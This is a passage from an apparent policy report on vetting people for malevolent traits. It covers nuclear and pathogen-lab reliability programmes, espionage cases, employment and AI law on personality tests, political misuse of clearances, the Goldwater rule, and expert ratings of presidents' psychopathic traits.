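Nuclear power plant operators decide who may enter sensitive areas without an escort. Applicants take a written personality test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose results raise concerns. Operators also check criminal and credit records and train staff to report worrying behaviour.

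The US government proposed loosening parts of this system in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would end repeat credit checks, which the commission says add little value. It would also drop the annual supervisor's review for workers whose supervisors see them often enough to judge them. Some plants could stop psychological testing if they showed that saboteurs had no achievable way to cause a serious accident there. In July, the commission's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gave the public more time to respond.

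The exemption for low-risk plants follows the same logic as the cost rule for exclusion, because an intrusive test makes more sense where one person could do great damage. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) provided for the Human Reliability Program to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extends it. This rule was due to take effect on that date unless it drew significant objections. The department gave many of its other regulations only one year, but allowed this programme five because it considered the programme important for protecting people and nuclear material.

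### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his charge, and he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted. Ivins killed himself in 2008 when prosecutors were about to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports that a separate review found the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt.

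A federal judge let a nine-member panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists and other specialists, examine Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* summarises the panel's 2011 report. Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, two years before he started at the laboratory with a "secret" clearance. When the attacks happened, his psychiatrist from that time immediately wondered whether he was responsible, despite not having seen him for two decades. The FBI had suspected Ivins since 2004 but did not question any of his mental health providers until July 2008, when he was committed to hospital. According to Lawfare, the panel believed that this commitment prevented a mass shooting.

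The panel concluded that Ivins's history should have ruled out a clearance. CBS News reports that Ivins left this history off the annual medical forms, and that background investigators did not follow up the clues he gave. They could have obtained the records, because Ivins had signed several waivers of medical privacy. Long-standing colleagues also failed to report signs of trouble. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the panel described a man who juggled and played the organ in church while engaging in decades of "concealment and deceit".

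This is the strongest case for checking records and interviewing people who know a candidate, since the panel complained that nobody used the available information. It is weaker evidence for personality tests, because someone who hid a psychiatric history on a form could also have hidden things on a questionnaire.

Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The panel knew whom the FBI blamed before it opened the files, and it treated the psychiatric history as further circumstantial evidence of guilt. Very few of the many people who have had psychiatric treatment ever attack anyone. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a profile of a typical bioterrorist exists. A rule that punished scientists for having had treatment could also give them a reason to avoid psychiatrists or lie about seeing them.

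### The 2009 advice on pathogen laboratories

After the FBI named Ivins, the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, whether everyone working with the most dangerous pathogens should join a formal reliability programme like those for nuclear weapons. The board advised against it in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). "Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that the government regulates because they could severely threaten people, animals or plants.

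Scientists already had to pass a federal Security Risk Assessment, introduced after the attacks, which checks databases for criminal records, terrorist ties and immigration status. It excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and anyone committed to a mental institution. The FBI also rechecked approved scientists about every six months. The assessment would probably not have excluded Ivins on psychiatric grounds before 2008, because he had sought treatment but had not been committed.

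The board found "very little evidence" that the extra tests in a reliability programme could identify people who pose an insider threat. It also argued that pathogens differ from nuclear material. Most occur in nature, and a scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so guarding laboratory stocks removes only part of the danger. Much of the research also takes place openly in universities. Burdensome checks could drive talented scientists into other fields or move the work abroad, which would leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The checks might even increase the threat by isolating the scientists who stayed.

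Instead, the board recommended improving the existing assessment and building a culture in which scientists feel responsible for security and raise concerns. It thought engaged leadership was a better defence than testing, but it based this view largely on the opinions of people it consulted. By the standard it applied to psychological tests, that evidence was also thin. Nobody had briefed the board on how reliability checks had worked in the anthrax case, and the panel's findings about Ivins came out almost two years later.

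In 2012 the government created a category for the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, in line with the board's advice to divide the list by risk. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so.

### Spies and leakers who passed the checks

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. Screening failed in different ways in three well-known cases.

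Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test or required him to disclose his finances in detail. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a superior about suspicious cash at Hanssen's home, but the FBI did not investigate. The bureau identified him from a file it bought from a Russian source.

Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists a large number of secret documents in 2013. A private company had done his latest background check two years earlier, and government reviewers later judged the check inadequate. The Justice Department separately accused the company of skipping quality reviews in at least 665,000 investigations, though Snowden's was not necessarily one of them. Snowden has said that he wanted to expose mass surveillance. Even a perfect test for malevolent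 traits might have cleared him, because people can break rules for reasons unrelated to cruelty.

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, pleaded guilty in 2024 to sharing secret documents online. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and an Air Force investigation found that some of them deliberately failed to report all they knew. Teixeira held a clearance after the Defense Department introduced continuous vetting, but the automated checks could not reveal what his colleagues had not reported.

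These cases do not show how often vetting fails. Anyone who betrays secrets from the inside must have passed vetting, and people who were rejected never had the chance to betray any. Showing that vetting does not work would require many more failures or a comparison group.

The record on violence is more discouraging. The Federation of American Scientists' *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says* quotes a panel of Pentagon advisers who found "little to no relationship" between the clearance guidelines and targeted violence. They warned that fixed lists of warning signs can produce many false alarms, and that someone planning an attack can learn to avoid the listed signs. They recommended concentrating on prevention, for instance by intervening when a person seems to be moving towards violence.

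### Deterrence and self-selection

No controlled study has shown that vetting reduces betrayal or sabotage, and a convincing one would be almost impossible to run. Suppose vetting cuts the number of people who betray secrets from 10 to 5 in every 100,000 with access. An experiment would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and one group would have to receive secrets without vetting. Agencies could get some evidence more easily by comparing the later conduct of people they cleared despite concerns with that of other staff, but any extra monitoring of the first group would distort the comparison.

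The biosecurity board found that fewer than 1% of scientists who underwent the federal assessment fell into an excluded category. It inferred that employers had already turned unsuitable people away or that the prospect of the check had put them off. Both explanations are plausible, but the low rate could also mean that few scientists fall into those categories in the first place, or that some concealed the relevant facts. Low failure rates in police integrity tests are equally ambiguous.

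Still, vetting arguably does more to discourage people than to catch them. People with large gambling debts or a hidden criminal past may never apply, and those who already have a clearance risk losing their jobs if they get into trouble and going to prison if they sell secrets. Hanssen's case suggests that detection often depends on luck or on a source inside a foreign service.

Background checks probably deter strategically malevolent people least, because their clean records give them little to fear. They might still behave well while colleagues are watching. Nuclear programmes use this in the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or its critical components. The rule limits what one person can do even if every check on their character has failed.

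## Rights, discrimination and political abuse of screening

Millions of people already accept intrusive vetting for jobs where they could do great damage, but that vetting mostly covers past conduct. Testing leaders for malevolent traits would go further by assessing their personalities. Whoever controls such a test could also use it against opponents. Althaus and Baumann raise several of these objections themselves.

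### Fairness, misreading and leaks

Someone who has harmed no one could lose a post because of a brain scan or any other trait test, whereas criminal law generally punishes acts rather than character. Advocates of screening can reply that turning someone down is not a punishment, since employers reject good applicants every day. But other employers can infer little from an ordinary rejection, while an official finding of malevolence would probably count against the applicant for every later job.

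Trait tests can also seem unfair because people cannot change innate traits. Personality is only partly innate, but the objection still applies because people don't choose their upbringing either. Althaus and Baumann cite estimates that genes account for roughly 30% to 50% of the differences between adults' personalities, and that most of the rest comes from individual experience, chance and measurement error. These percentages describe a population and do not show how much one person could change. Selecting for intelligence is an imperfect comparison because a low intelligence score carries much less moral condemnation than a high score for malevolent traits.

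Harmless autistic people would be especially likely to fail screening. Althaus and Baumann note that autistic people tend to have less of certain forms of empathy but are no more malevolent than average. An interviewer might mistake a flat voice for shallow emotion or a blunt answer for callousness, and be too lenient with someone charming. Eye tracking, which could catch people who avoid looking at distressing pictures, might also flag autistic people who find faces uncomfortable to look at. Assessors would wrongly fail fewer autistic people if they knew about autism and checked how each person had treated others.

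Even an inaccurate score could ruin a career if it leaked. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, so official secrecy offers little protection. An agency could destroy the raw answers and keep only the decision, but the person screened would then have little evidence to use in challenging it.

Testing could also spread to ordinary jobs. Private employers in the United States were giving an estimated two million polygraph tests a year by the mid-1980s, many of them to people in shops and warehouses. Congress then banned most of this testing, so such spread can be reversed, but many people had already been tested by then.

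The comparison with security clearances answers part of this. It shows that people will give up a lot of privacy for a sensitive post, and that society can limit the most intrusive checks to a minority of jobs. It is a weaker defence of trait tests, because a clearance applicant can dispute a debt or an arrest with documents, while it is hard to imagine a document that would disprove callousness.

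### Employment law in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to require a medical examination before offering someone a job. The Seventh Circuit's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) shows how this can affect personality tests. Rent-A-Center made employees who wanted a promotion take nine tests. These included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists also use to help diagnose mental disorders. The company refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" from its preferred profile.

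Three brothers who worked for Rent-A-Center sued. The company replied that the inventory measured only personality and mood, such as the sadness people feel when their baseball team loses. The judges questioned why a company would want to reject someone for a passing mood. They ruled that the inventory was a medical examination, even though no psychologist had interpreted the answers, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and its use could hurt the job prospects of people with such an illness.

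The brothers lost a separate privacy claim. The company had kept results in a filing cabinet that it locked only at night, and someone could have seen them in the fax machine. The court agreed that sharing full results would probably be highly offensive, but the brothers could not show that they had been shared. A candidate who feared a leak but could not prove one might also lose under similar privacy law.

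The court relied on federal guidance that treats tests for mental disorders as medical but tests of honesty, preferences and habits as non-medical. A short questionnaire about flattery and revenge might therefore be lawful before a job offer. The PCL-R looks much more like a medical examination, since psychologists usually administer it, often in psychiatric institutions. Courts have sometimes disagreed about which tests are medical. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over tests based on the MMPI.

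An employer can require a medical examination after making a job offer if everyone entering that kind of job has to take one. Once someone has started work, any examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. A company could presumably show this more easily for an engineer who can disable an AI system's safeguards than for the manager of a furniture shop.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie-detector tests. It has exceptions for security firms, some drug companies and investigations of specific losses such as theft. It does not apply to government employers, and the federal government may test some contractors' staff. The Act's definition of a lie detector includes devices other than polygraphs that are used to judge whether someone is lying, so it would probably cover a brain scan used for that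 purpose. A scan for callousness would not measure honesty, but it would probably count as a medical examination.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports a complaint that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. It suggests that Congress could override the procedural rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Former colleagues might speak more freely if the candidate could not read the report, but the candidate would then find it harder to expose a smear.

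### Data protection and AI law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not ban personality tests, but an employer needs a legal basis for using the results. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an applicant who refuses may not be hired. Diagnoses and other health data have extra protection. Applicants can generally see the data an employer holds about them, and the regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects.

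Two bans in the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. One forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore could not use AI to look for pleasure on applicants' faces while they watched someone suffer. The other forbids using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

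These bans still allow many kinds of screening. A psychologist could still score a questionnaire by hand, and predicting that a minister will be reckless is not predicting a crime. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the data protection regulation does not cover national security. Governments therefore have the most freedom to test people for some of the most powerful posts, where political abuse would also do the most harm.

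### Dissidents, suspected communists and gay employees

Soviet psychiatrists helped the state confine dissidents in mental hospitals, especially from the 1960s to the 1980s. A common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia". Andrei Snezhnevsky's influential Moscow school of psychiatry defined it so broadly that someone could have it without hallucinations or other obvious symptoms, and psychiatrists could treat a passion for reforming society as a sign of illness. A second opinion offers little protection when the state chooses who gives it. In 1969 a panel in Tashkent found Pyotr Grigorenko, a former general who campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars, to be sane, but a second panel, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, then declared him mentally ill.

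The idea of strategic malevolence would be easy to misuse in the same way. Strategically malevolent people hide their traits by definition, so an accuser could dismiss a clean record, kind behaviour and good test results as concealment. To guard against this, a screening body would have to specify beforehand what evidence would clear someone.

Democracies have abused screening too. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees. Dorothy Bailey lost a government job after unnamed informants accused her of communist ties, and even the board that heard her case did not know who the informants were. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and in 1951 the Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place. Anonymity encourages informants to be candid about powerful people, but it made the accusations against Bailey almost impossible to rebut.

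In 1953 President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for investigating federal employees, and thousands of gay people lost their jobs in this period. Officials argued that blackmailers could exploit gay employees, but a 1950 Senate inquiry had offered only one example, an Austrian intelligence officer from before the First World War. The policy gave blackmailers leverage, because exposure meant dismissal. The civil service dropped its general ban in 1975, and a 1995 order stopped agencies from denying clearances solely because of sexual orientation.

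### Clearances and loyalty tests since 2025

The Trump administration has revoked the security clearances of many people it saw as opponents. The Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) reports that a March 2025 order named 15 people, including Joe Biden and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and said it was no longer in the national interest for them to keep their clearances. In August 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, some of whom had worked on the intelligence assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election on his behalf.

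In August 2026 the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary, and accused him of disclosing sensitive information about a jet that Qatar had given to Trump. Kendall denied disclosing classified information and said he would sue. Mishandling secrets is a recognised reason to remove a clearance, so this case differs from a revocation justified only by the national interest. But outsiders can't easily tell whether such an accusation is sincere.

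Critics say agencies have also used tests and application forms to check loyalty. According to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *The FBI Is Using Polygraphs to Test Officials’ Loyalty* (2025), the FBI asked some staff during polygraph tests whether they had disparaged its director, Kash Patel. A federal hiring plan introduced in May 2025 asks applicants for many jobs how they would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities. Three unions sued over this question, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*.

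The government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, replied that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions could not consider political beliefs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*. In June 2026, seven months after they sued, the unions were still waiting for a ruling. Even if they win, the ruling may come too late for people the essays have already discouraged from applying.

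### Why courts rarely review clearance decisions

Much of the courts' reluctance goes back to the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Without a clearance, he lost his job. The Court ruled that the federal board that hears employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it had judged Egan correctly.

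In *Egan*, the Court reasoned that nobody has a "right" to a clearance and that outsiders lack the expertise to decide how much risk an agency should accept. It added that a clearance decision predicts a person's behaviour without judging their character. This makes the case an awkward precedent for malevolence tests, which would openly judge character.

*Egan* may also be narrower than officials suggest. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) points out that the case began as a dispute about what Congress had intended, although people often cite it for broad presidential power. The opinion leaves Congress free to provide for review. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court ruled that a CIA employee who had lost his job after disclosing that he was gay could pursue constitutional claims. Still, Goldberg explains in *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* that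 getting a court to reconsider the merits of an individual clearance decision is close to impossible.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers and one of the 15 people named in March 2025, found a partial way around this. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* reports that a judge ordered the government in December 2025 to stop enforcing the revocation against him. The judge found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for representing its critics and violated due process by damaging his reputation and shutting him out of his profession without individual review. He did not decide whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets. Someone a government publicly labelled malevolent might be able to make a similar argument.

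The government appealed. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that a government lawyer told the appeals court in May 2026 that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the motive was race, religion or someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. The government had said in January that it would obey the judge's order during the appeal, but it left open revoking Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, so a court victory can be temporary.

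### Who screens the screeners

A body that could end political careers would attract the people it is supposed to exclude. They could abuse it without falsifying any results, by testing only their rivals, moving the cut-off, leaking a score or redefining the traits. In discussing genetic selection, Althaus and Baumann warn that a regime could brand rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies". A regime could do the same with a personality test. Testing the screeners first would not solve the problem, because whoever ran that test could abuse it too.

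Screening a superior is risky for employees even without a plot. Six career employees were suspended over a polygraph that the head of the federal cybersecurity agency failed, and three senior Democrats in Congress objected in a December 2025 letter (Thompson, Himes and Swalwell, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security said that staff had misled the agency head into taking an unsanctioned test. Whether or not that is true, the suspensions may make other employees reluctant to arrange a test of their boss.

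Courts and auditors face the same regress, and democracies manage it by dividing power so that nobody has to be fully trusted. Selecting assessors at random helps only if a political faction does not control the list of who is qualified. Suppose a faction controls a tenth of qualified assessors, and a panel of five is drawn at random and decides by majority. The faction would control the panel less than 1% of the time. If it also chose who counted as qualified, and filled half the pool with its supporters, it would control the panel half the time.

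Other safeguards have similar gaps.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | One official deciding the result | Someone appoints, pays and can perhaps dismiss its members |
| Published criteria | Inventing a reason to exclude one opponent | Candidates can prepare, and officials may ignore the criteria |
| Appeal with access to the evidence | Uncorrected mistakes and smears | Informants risk exposure, and an election may be over before a decision |
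| Separate bodies to set rules, test and decide | Control through a single appointment | One party may control them all |
| Testing every candidate at the same stage | Testing only one's rivals | More harmless people fail, and incumbents may set the timing |

Recent events show how some of these protections can fail. In 2025 President Trump removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, the body to which Egan had appealed, and the board then went months without enough members to decide cases. Published criteria did not prevent the disputed revocations either. A lawyer for firms that Trump had targeted argued in court that the president had bypassed the usual 13-step analysis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026).

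A right to appeal offers little protection if officials can refuse to hear the appeal. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that a divided court ordered the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let intelligence officers challenge their dismissals. The agencies had fired them over assignments related to diversity and accessibility. The government then asked the full court to review the decision.

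Limiting how scores are used may protect against abuse better than perfecting the panel. If a high score could only trigger an investigation of someone's conduct, a faction that captured the testing body would gain less, and the accused could answer specific allegations. But the faction could still leak scores or open repeated investigations, and a malevolent candidate with no known misconduct would still pass the screening.

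## Judging political leaders from a distance, and the Goldwater rule

A politician can refuse a questionnaire, an interview or a brain scan, but has usually left decades of speeches, decisions and public behaviour for others to study. Psychiatrists, intelligence analysts and historians have used this material to assess leaders, and language models are now used for the same purpose. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule forbids its members to give such assessments publicly unless they have examined the person and have permission. The rule grew out of the 1964 presidential election.

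### The Fact magazine survey

Shortly before the 1964 presidential election, Fact magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. PsychiatryOnline's *Electoral History Lesson* reports that 2,417 replied, of whom 1,189 called him unfit, 657 called him fit and 571 said they did not know enough to answer. The magazine put the 1,189 figure on its cover, although it was less than half of the replies and under a tenth of the psychiatrists asked. Of those who gave a verdict, 36% called him fit.

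Levin (2016), in *Goldwater Rule's Origins Based on Long-Ago Controversy*, quotes psychiatrists who diagnosed Goldwater with chronic psychosis or paranoid schizophrenia and compared him to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A former Air Force flight surgeon replied that Goldwater could not fly jets if he were emotionally unstable. Another psychiatrist found Goldwater's politics frightening but would not call him unfit. Levin thinks many of the hostile replies expressed political bias in psychiatric terms, and notes that many of the people who wrote them asked the magazine to withhold their names.

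Goldwater sued for libel. As a public figure, he had to show that the defendants knew their claims were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. The jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, $50,000 from the magazine and $25,000 from its publisher, Ralph Ginzburg. An appeals court upheld the verdict, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1970. Justice Black (1970) dissented. He accepted that the jury had grounds to find the articles reckless, but argued that the public has a right to scrutinise the character of anyone who seeks the presidency, and that false claims may be an inevitable part of that scrutiny.

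### What the rule forbids

The American Psychiatric Association had warned Fact magazine that it would disavow the survey. In 1973 it added Section 7.3 to its ethical principles, which makes it unethical for psychiatrists to offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation. They may still explain mental health issues to the public in general terms.

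In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump took office, the association's ethics committee defined "professional opinion" more fully. According to MDedge, the term covers any opinion about a person's emotions, behaviour or speech that draws on psychiatric training, not only diagnoses. Several prominent psychiatrists accused the association of broadening the rule. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* points out in the association's defence that the 1973 text never mentioned diagnosis.

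The rule binds only members of the American Psychiatric Association and is not a law. Psychologists have no comparable rule. The American Psychoanalytic Association's ethics code does not cover public commentary either, according to Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017).

### Whether psychiatrists should speak

The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Calls for End to 'Armchair' Psychiatry* argues that a proper evaluation requires medical records and an examination of the person's mental state, which television appearances and tweets cannot replace. The Goldwater rule also protects the profession, because a politician's supporters may stop trusting psychiatrists who publicly call that politician ill.

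The psychologist Davis (2018) defends the rule on different grounds in *Questioning the Goldwater Rule*. Davis accepts that public records can sometimes support a judgement, but thinks that everyone is entitled to privacy about their health and that using a diagnosis as an insult harms other people who have the condition. Davis argues that psychologists with well-founded worries should raise them through the legal process for challenging a leader's authority, where lawyers for both sides can question the evidence.

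Opponents of the rule often invoke a duty to warn. The phrase comes from US law, which in some states requires therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens. A president is not the patient of the psychiatrists who comment from afar, so their duty can only be moral. The best-known attempt to act on it is *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017), a collection of essays by 27 mental health experts. Its editor, the forensic psychiatrist Bandy Lee, argued that the contributors were assessing danger, not diagnosing. KWI Blog's *„Goldwater Rule“ und „Trump Duty“ II* (2024) calls this distinction an easily exposed pretext. That is harsh, since a person can be dangerous without being ill, but a psychiatrist's opinion that a particular president is dangerous still seems to fall under the 2017 definition.

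A more serious scientific challenge comes from Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017), who argue in *The Goldwater Rule* that the ban rests on dubious assumptions about the value of interviews. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld summarised the evidence in *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump* (2017). Interviews depend largely on a person's own account, which is often less valid than reports from people who know them. Interviewers usually cannot tell when someone is managing the impression they make, and adding an interview to plentiful evidence about behaviour can even reduce accuracy. Kroll and Pouncey add in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* that expert witnesses and biographers already make diagnoses without interviews. An examination does not guarantee an honest diagnosis either, since Soviet psychiatrists examined the dissidents they declared insane.

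This evidence undermines the claim that an interview is always necessary, but it does not show that public material is good enough. Much of a politician's public record comes from speechwriters, allies and opponents. Lilienfeld wanted to retire the rule but still thought psychiatrists should usually keep quiet. He criticised much of Lee's book for speculating about unconscious conflicts, and wanted experts who did speak to discuss only observable behaviour.

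The psychiatrist Allen Frances goes further and considers a leader's diagnosis a distraction from their conduct. Lilienfeld replied that a valid diagnosis adds information. People with narcissistic personality disorder, for example, tend to make good first impressions that fade within months, and they rarely change. But these are average tendencies, and a voter who has watched a politician for ten years may learn little from them.

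On April 30, 2026, a group of 36 physicians and other mental health experts called for Trump's removal from office. In their statement, which appears in IPPNW's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), they cited what they saw as rambling speech, grandiose beliefs, poor impulse control and threats against opponents. They acknowledged that they had not examined him and said that a formal diagnosis was not their role, but concluded that he was mentally unfit. Two senators' offices had the statement entered into the Congressional Record. The experts mainly argued that his mental state had deteriorated, which is different from claiming that he has lasting malevolent traits.

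In October 2026, *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described the rule as still in force. The following month, Reddy (2026), in *Hate Trump all you want*, called diagnosing a leader from a distance bad science and said that fitness should be judged on medical evidence. But the public cannot get such evidence unless the leader agrees to an examination or someone has the power to require one.

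### Profiles by intelligence agencies

Governments have long profiled foreign leaders who would never agree to a test. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (Dekleva, 2018) traces the practice to 1943, when the psychoanalyst Walter Langer analysed Hitler for the US wartime intelligence service. Langer's team used speeches, films of rallies, medical reports, secret intelligence and accounts from people who had met Hitler. The team considered suicide the most likely way Hitler's life would end.

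The psychiatrist Jerrold Post joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1965 and founded a unit that did similar work. Its psychiatrists, historians, anthropologists and other specialists traced a leader's life from childhood and looked for patterns in the leader's relationships, decisions and writings. President Carter used the unit's profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat to prepare for the Camp David peace talks. He needed to know how each man might respond to an offer, which is a much narrower question than whether someone is safe to hold power.

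These profiles are narratives, so two analysts' assessments can't be compared by score. Dekleva, who has published many profiles, acknowledges that nobody has rigorously tested how well Post's methods work and that some of Post's predictions were wrong. Defectors may exaggerate, and an analyst may misread someone from another culture. A single bad source can also badly distort a profile. In 1993 the CIA told members of Congress that Haiti's exiled president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, had been a patient in a Canadian psychiatric hospital, but journalists reported that the hospital had no record of him.

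Dekleva fears that the Goldwater rule deters younger psychiatrists from this work. How far the rule applies is disputed. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* describes the view of the psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi, who rejects the broadest reading because it would forbid well-documented profiling and work for the military.

### Experts' ratings of US presidents

Ratings by biographers produce numbers that other researchers can check. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer recruited 121 biographers, journalists and scholars, who completed 177 ratings of the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. The number of experts per president ranged from none to 13, about four on average. Their questionnaire had 596 items, 240 of them from a standard personality inventory. The experts had to describe each president as he was in the five years before taking office, to limit the influence of later events.

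Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012), in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, used these ratings to estimate psychopathic traits, though no expert had rated psychopathy directly. They applied formulas from earlier studies that combine ordinary traits, such as assertiveness and anxiety, into four scores. One is fearless dominance, the bold and socially confident side of psychopathy. The table gives the comparison with the public in standard deviations.

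| Estimated trait | Correlation between two experts | Presidents compared with the public | Outcomes linked to higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | 0.56 | +0.42 | Better ratings for leadership, persuasion and crisis management |
| Factor 1 (callous and manipulative traits) | 0.31 | +0.74 | Landslide victories, impeachment resolutions, bad character |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.34 | +0.06 | Impeachment resolutions, tolerating subordinates' misconduct, bad character |
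| Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial lifestyle) | 0.42 | +0.13 | The same three, plus lower ratings for integrity |

Averaging experts' ratings reduces the effect of their disagreements. With four raters, the formula for combining informants gives a reliability of 0.84 for fearless dominance but only 0.64 for Factor 1, which matters more for malevolence. The large gap between presidents and the public on Factor 1 may be partly due to biographers judging a president more harshly than friends and relatives judge an ordinary person.

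The performance ratings came mainly from two surveys, one of 62 historians and one of 238. Fearless dominance was modestly linked to overall performance, accounting for 3.6% of the variation in the first survey and 2.3% in the second by the researchers' own measure. It was not significantly related to integrity or moral authority. The study suggests that boldness helps presidents succeed, or at least earn higher ratings from historians, and it gives no reason to exclude bold people from office. Lilienfeld helped create the questionnaire behind the concept of fearless dominance, so he had some stake in the result.

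A separate estimate of callousness, called coldheartedness, had few significant links to success or failure, though presidents who scored higher did worse on pursuing equal justice and on willingness to compromise. With only 42 presidents, an ordinary correlation has to be about 0.3 or larger to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2013) linked narcissism in presidents to higher overall ratings, but also to impeachment resolutions and unethical behaviour.

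None of these outcomes is a good measure of harm. Members of Congress can introduce impeachment resolutions for partisan reasons. The bad-character scale covers bullying and abuse of power, but the same experts rated both it and the president's personality, so one unfavourable impression could have affected both ratings. An index of presidential greatness that Lilienfeld and colleagues also used counts years at war in a president's favour. The political scientists Maryann Gallagher and Susan Allen came closer to measuring harm in 2014, when they studied presidents' use of military force. They reported that presidents whom experts rated as more excitement-seeking were more likely to use it. But the use of force is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a president may use it to stop a massacre or to start a war of conquest.

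### Expert surveys of candidates

The political scientist Alessandro Nai has extended expert ratings to elections around the world. After an election, Nai asks scholars who know the country's politics to rate the main candidates on short personality scales, including some for the Dark Triad, and averages their answers. Researchers can then compare far more leaders than biographers could cover. But the scales contain only a few statements per trait, and most of the scholars have never met the candidates.

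In 2020 Nai and Emre Toros compared 14 leaders they classed as autocrats with more than 100 other candidates. Experts gave the autocrats higher scores for dark traits and lower scores for agreeableness. This fits Althaus and Baumann's view that malevolent people often reach power, but the experts already knew which leaders had jailed opponents or attacked the courts. If they inferred callousness from that conduct, the scores only restate that conduct.

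The raters' politics are also a problem. After Nai and Jürgen Maier published experts' profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2018, Joshua Wright and Monica Tomlinson argued in "Fooled by your own politics" that the ratings partly reflected the raters' own political views. High agreement among the experts would not rule this out, because most of them may dislike the same party. A survey could recruit equal numbers from each side and report their averages separately. But in some countries few scholars support the governing party, and those who oppose it may be afraid to answer.

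### Scoring speeches and other texts

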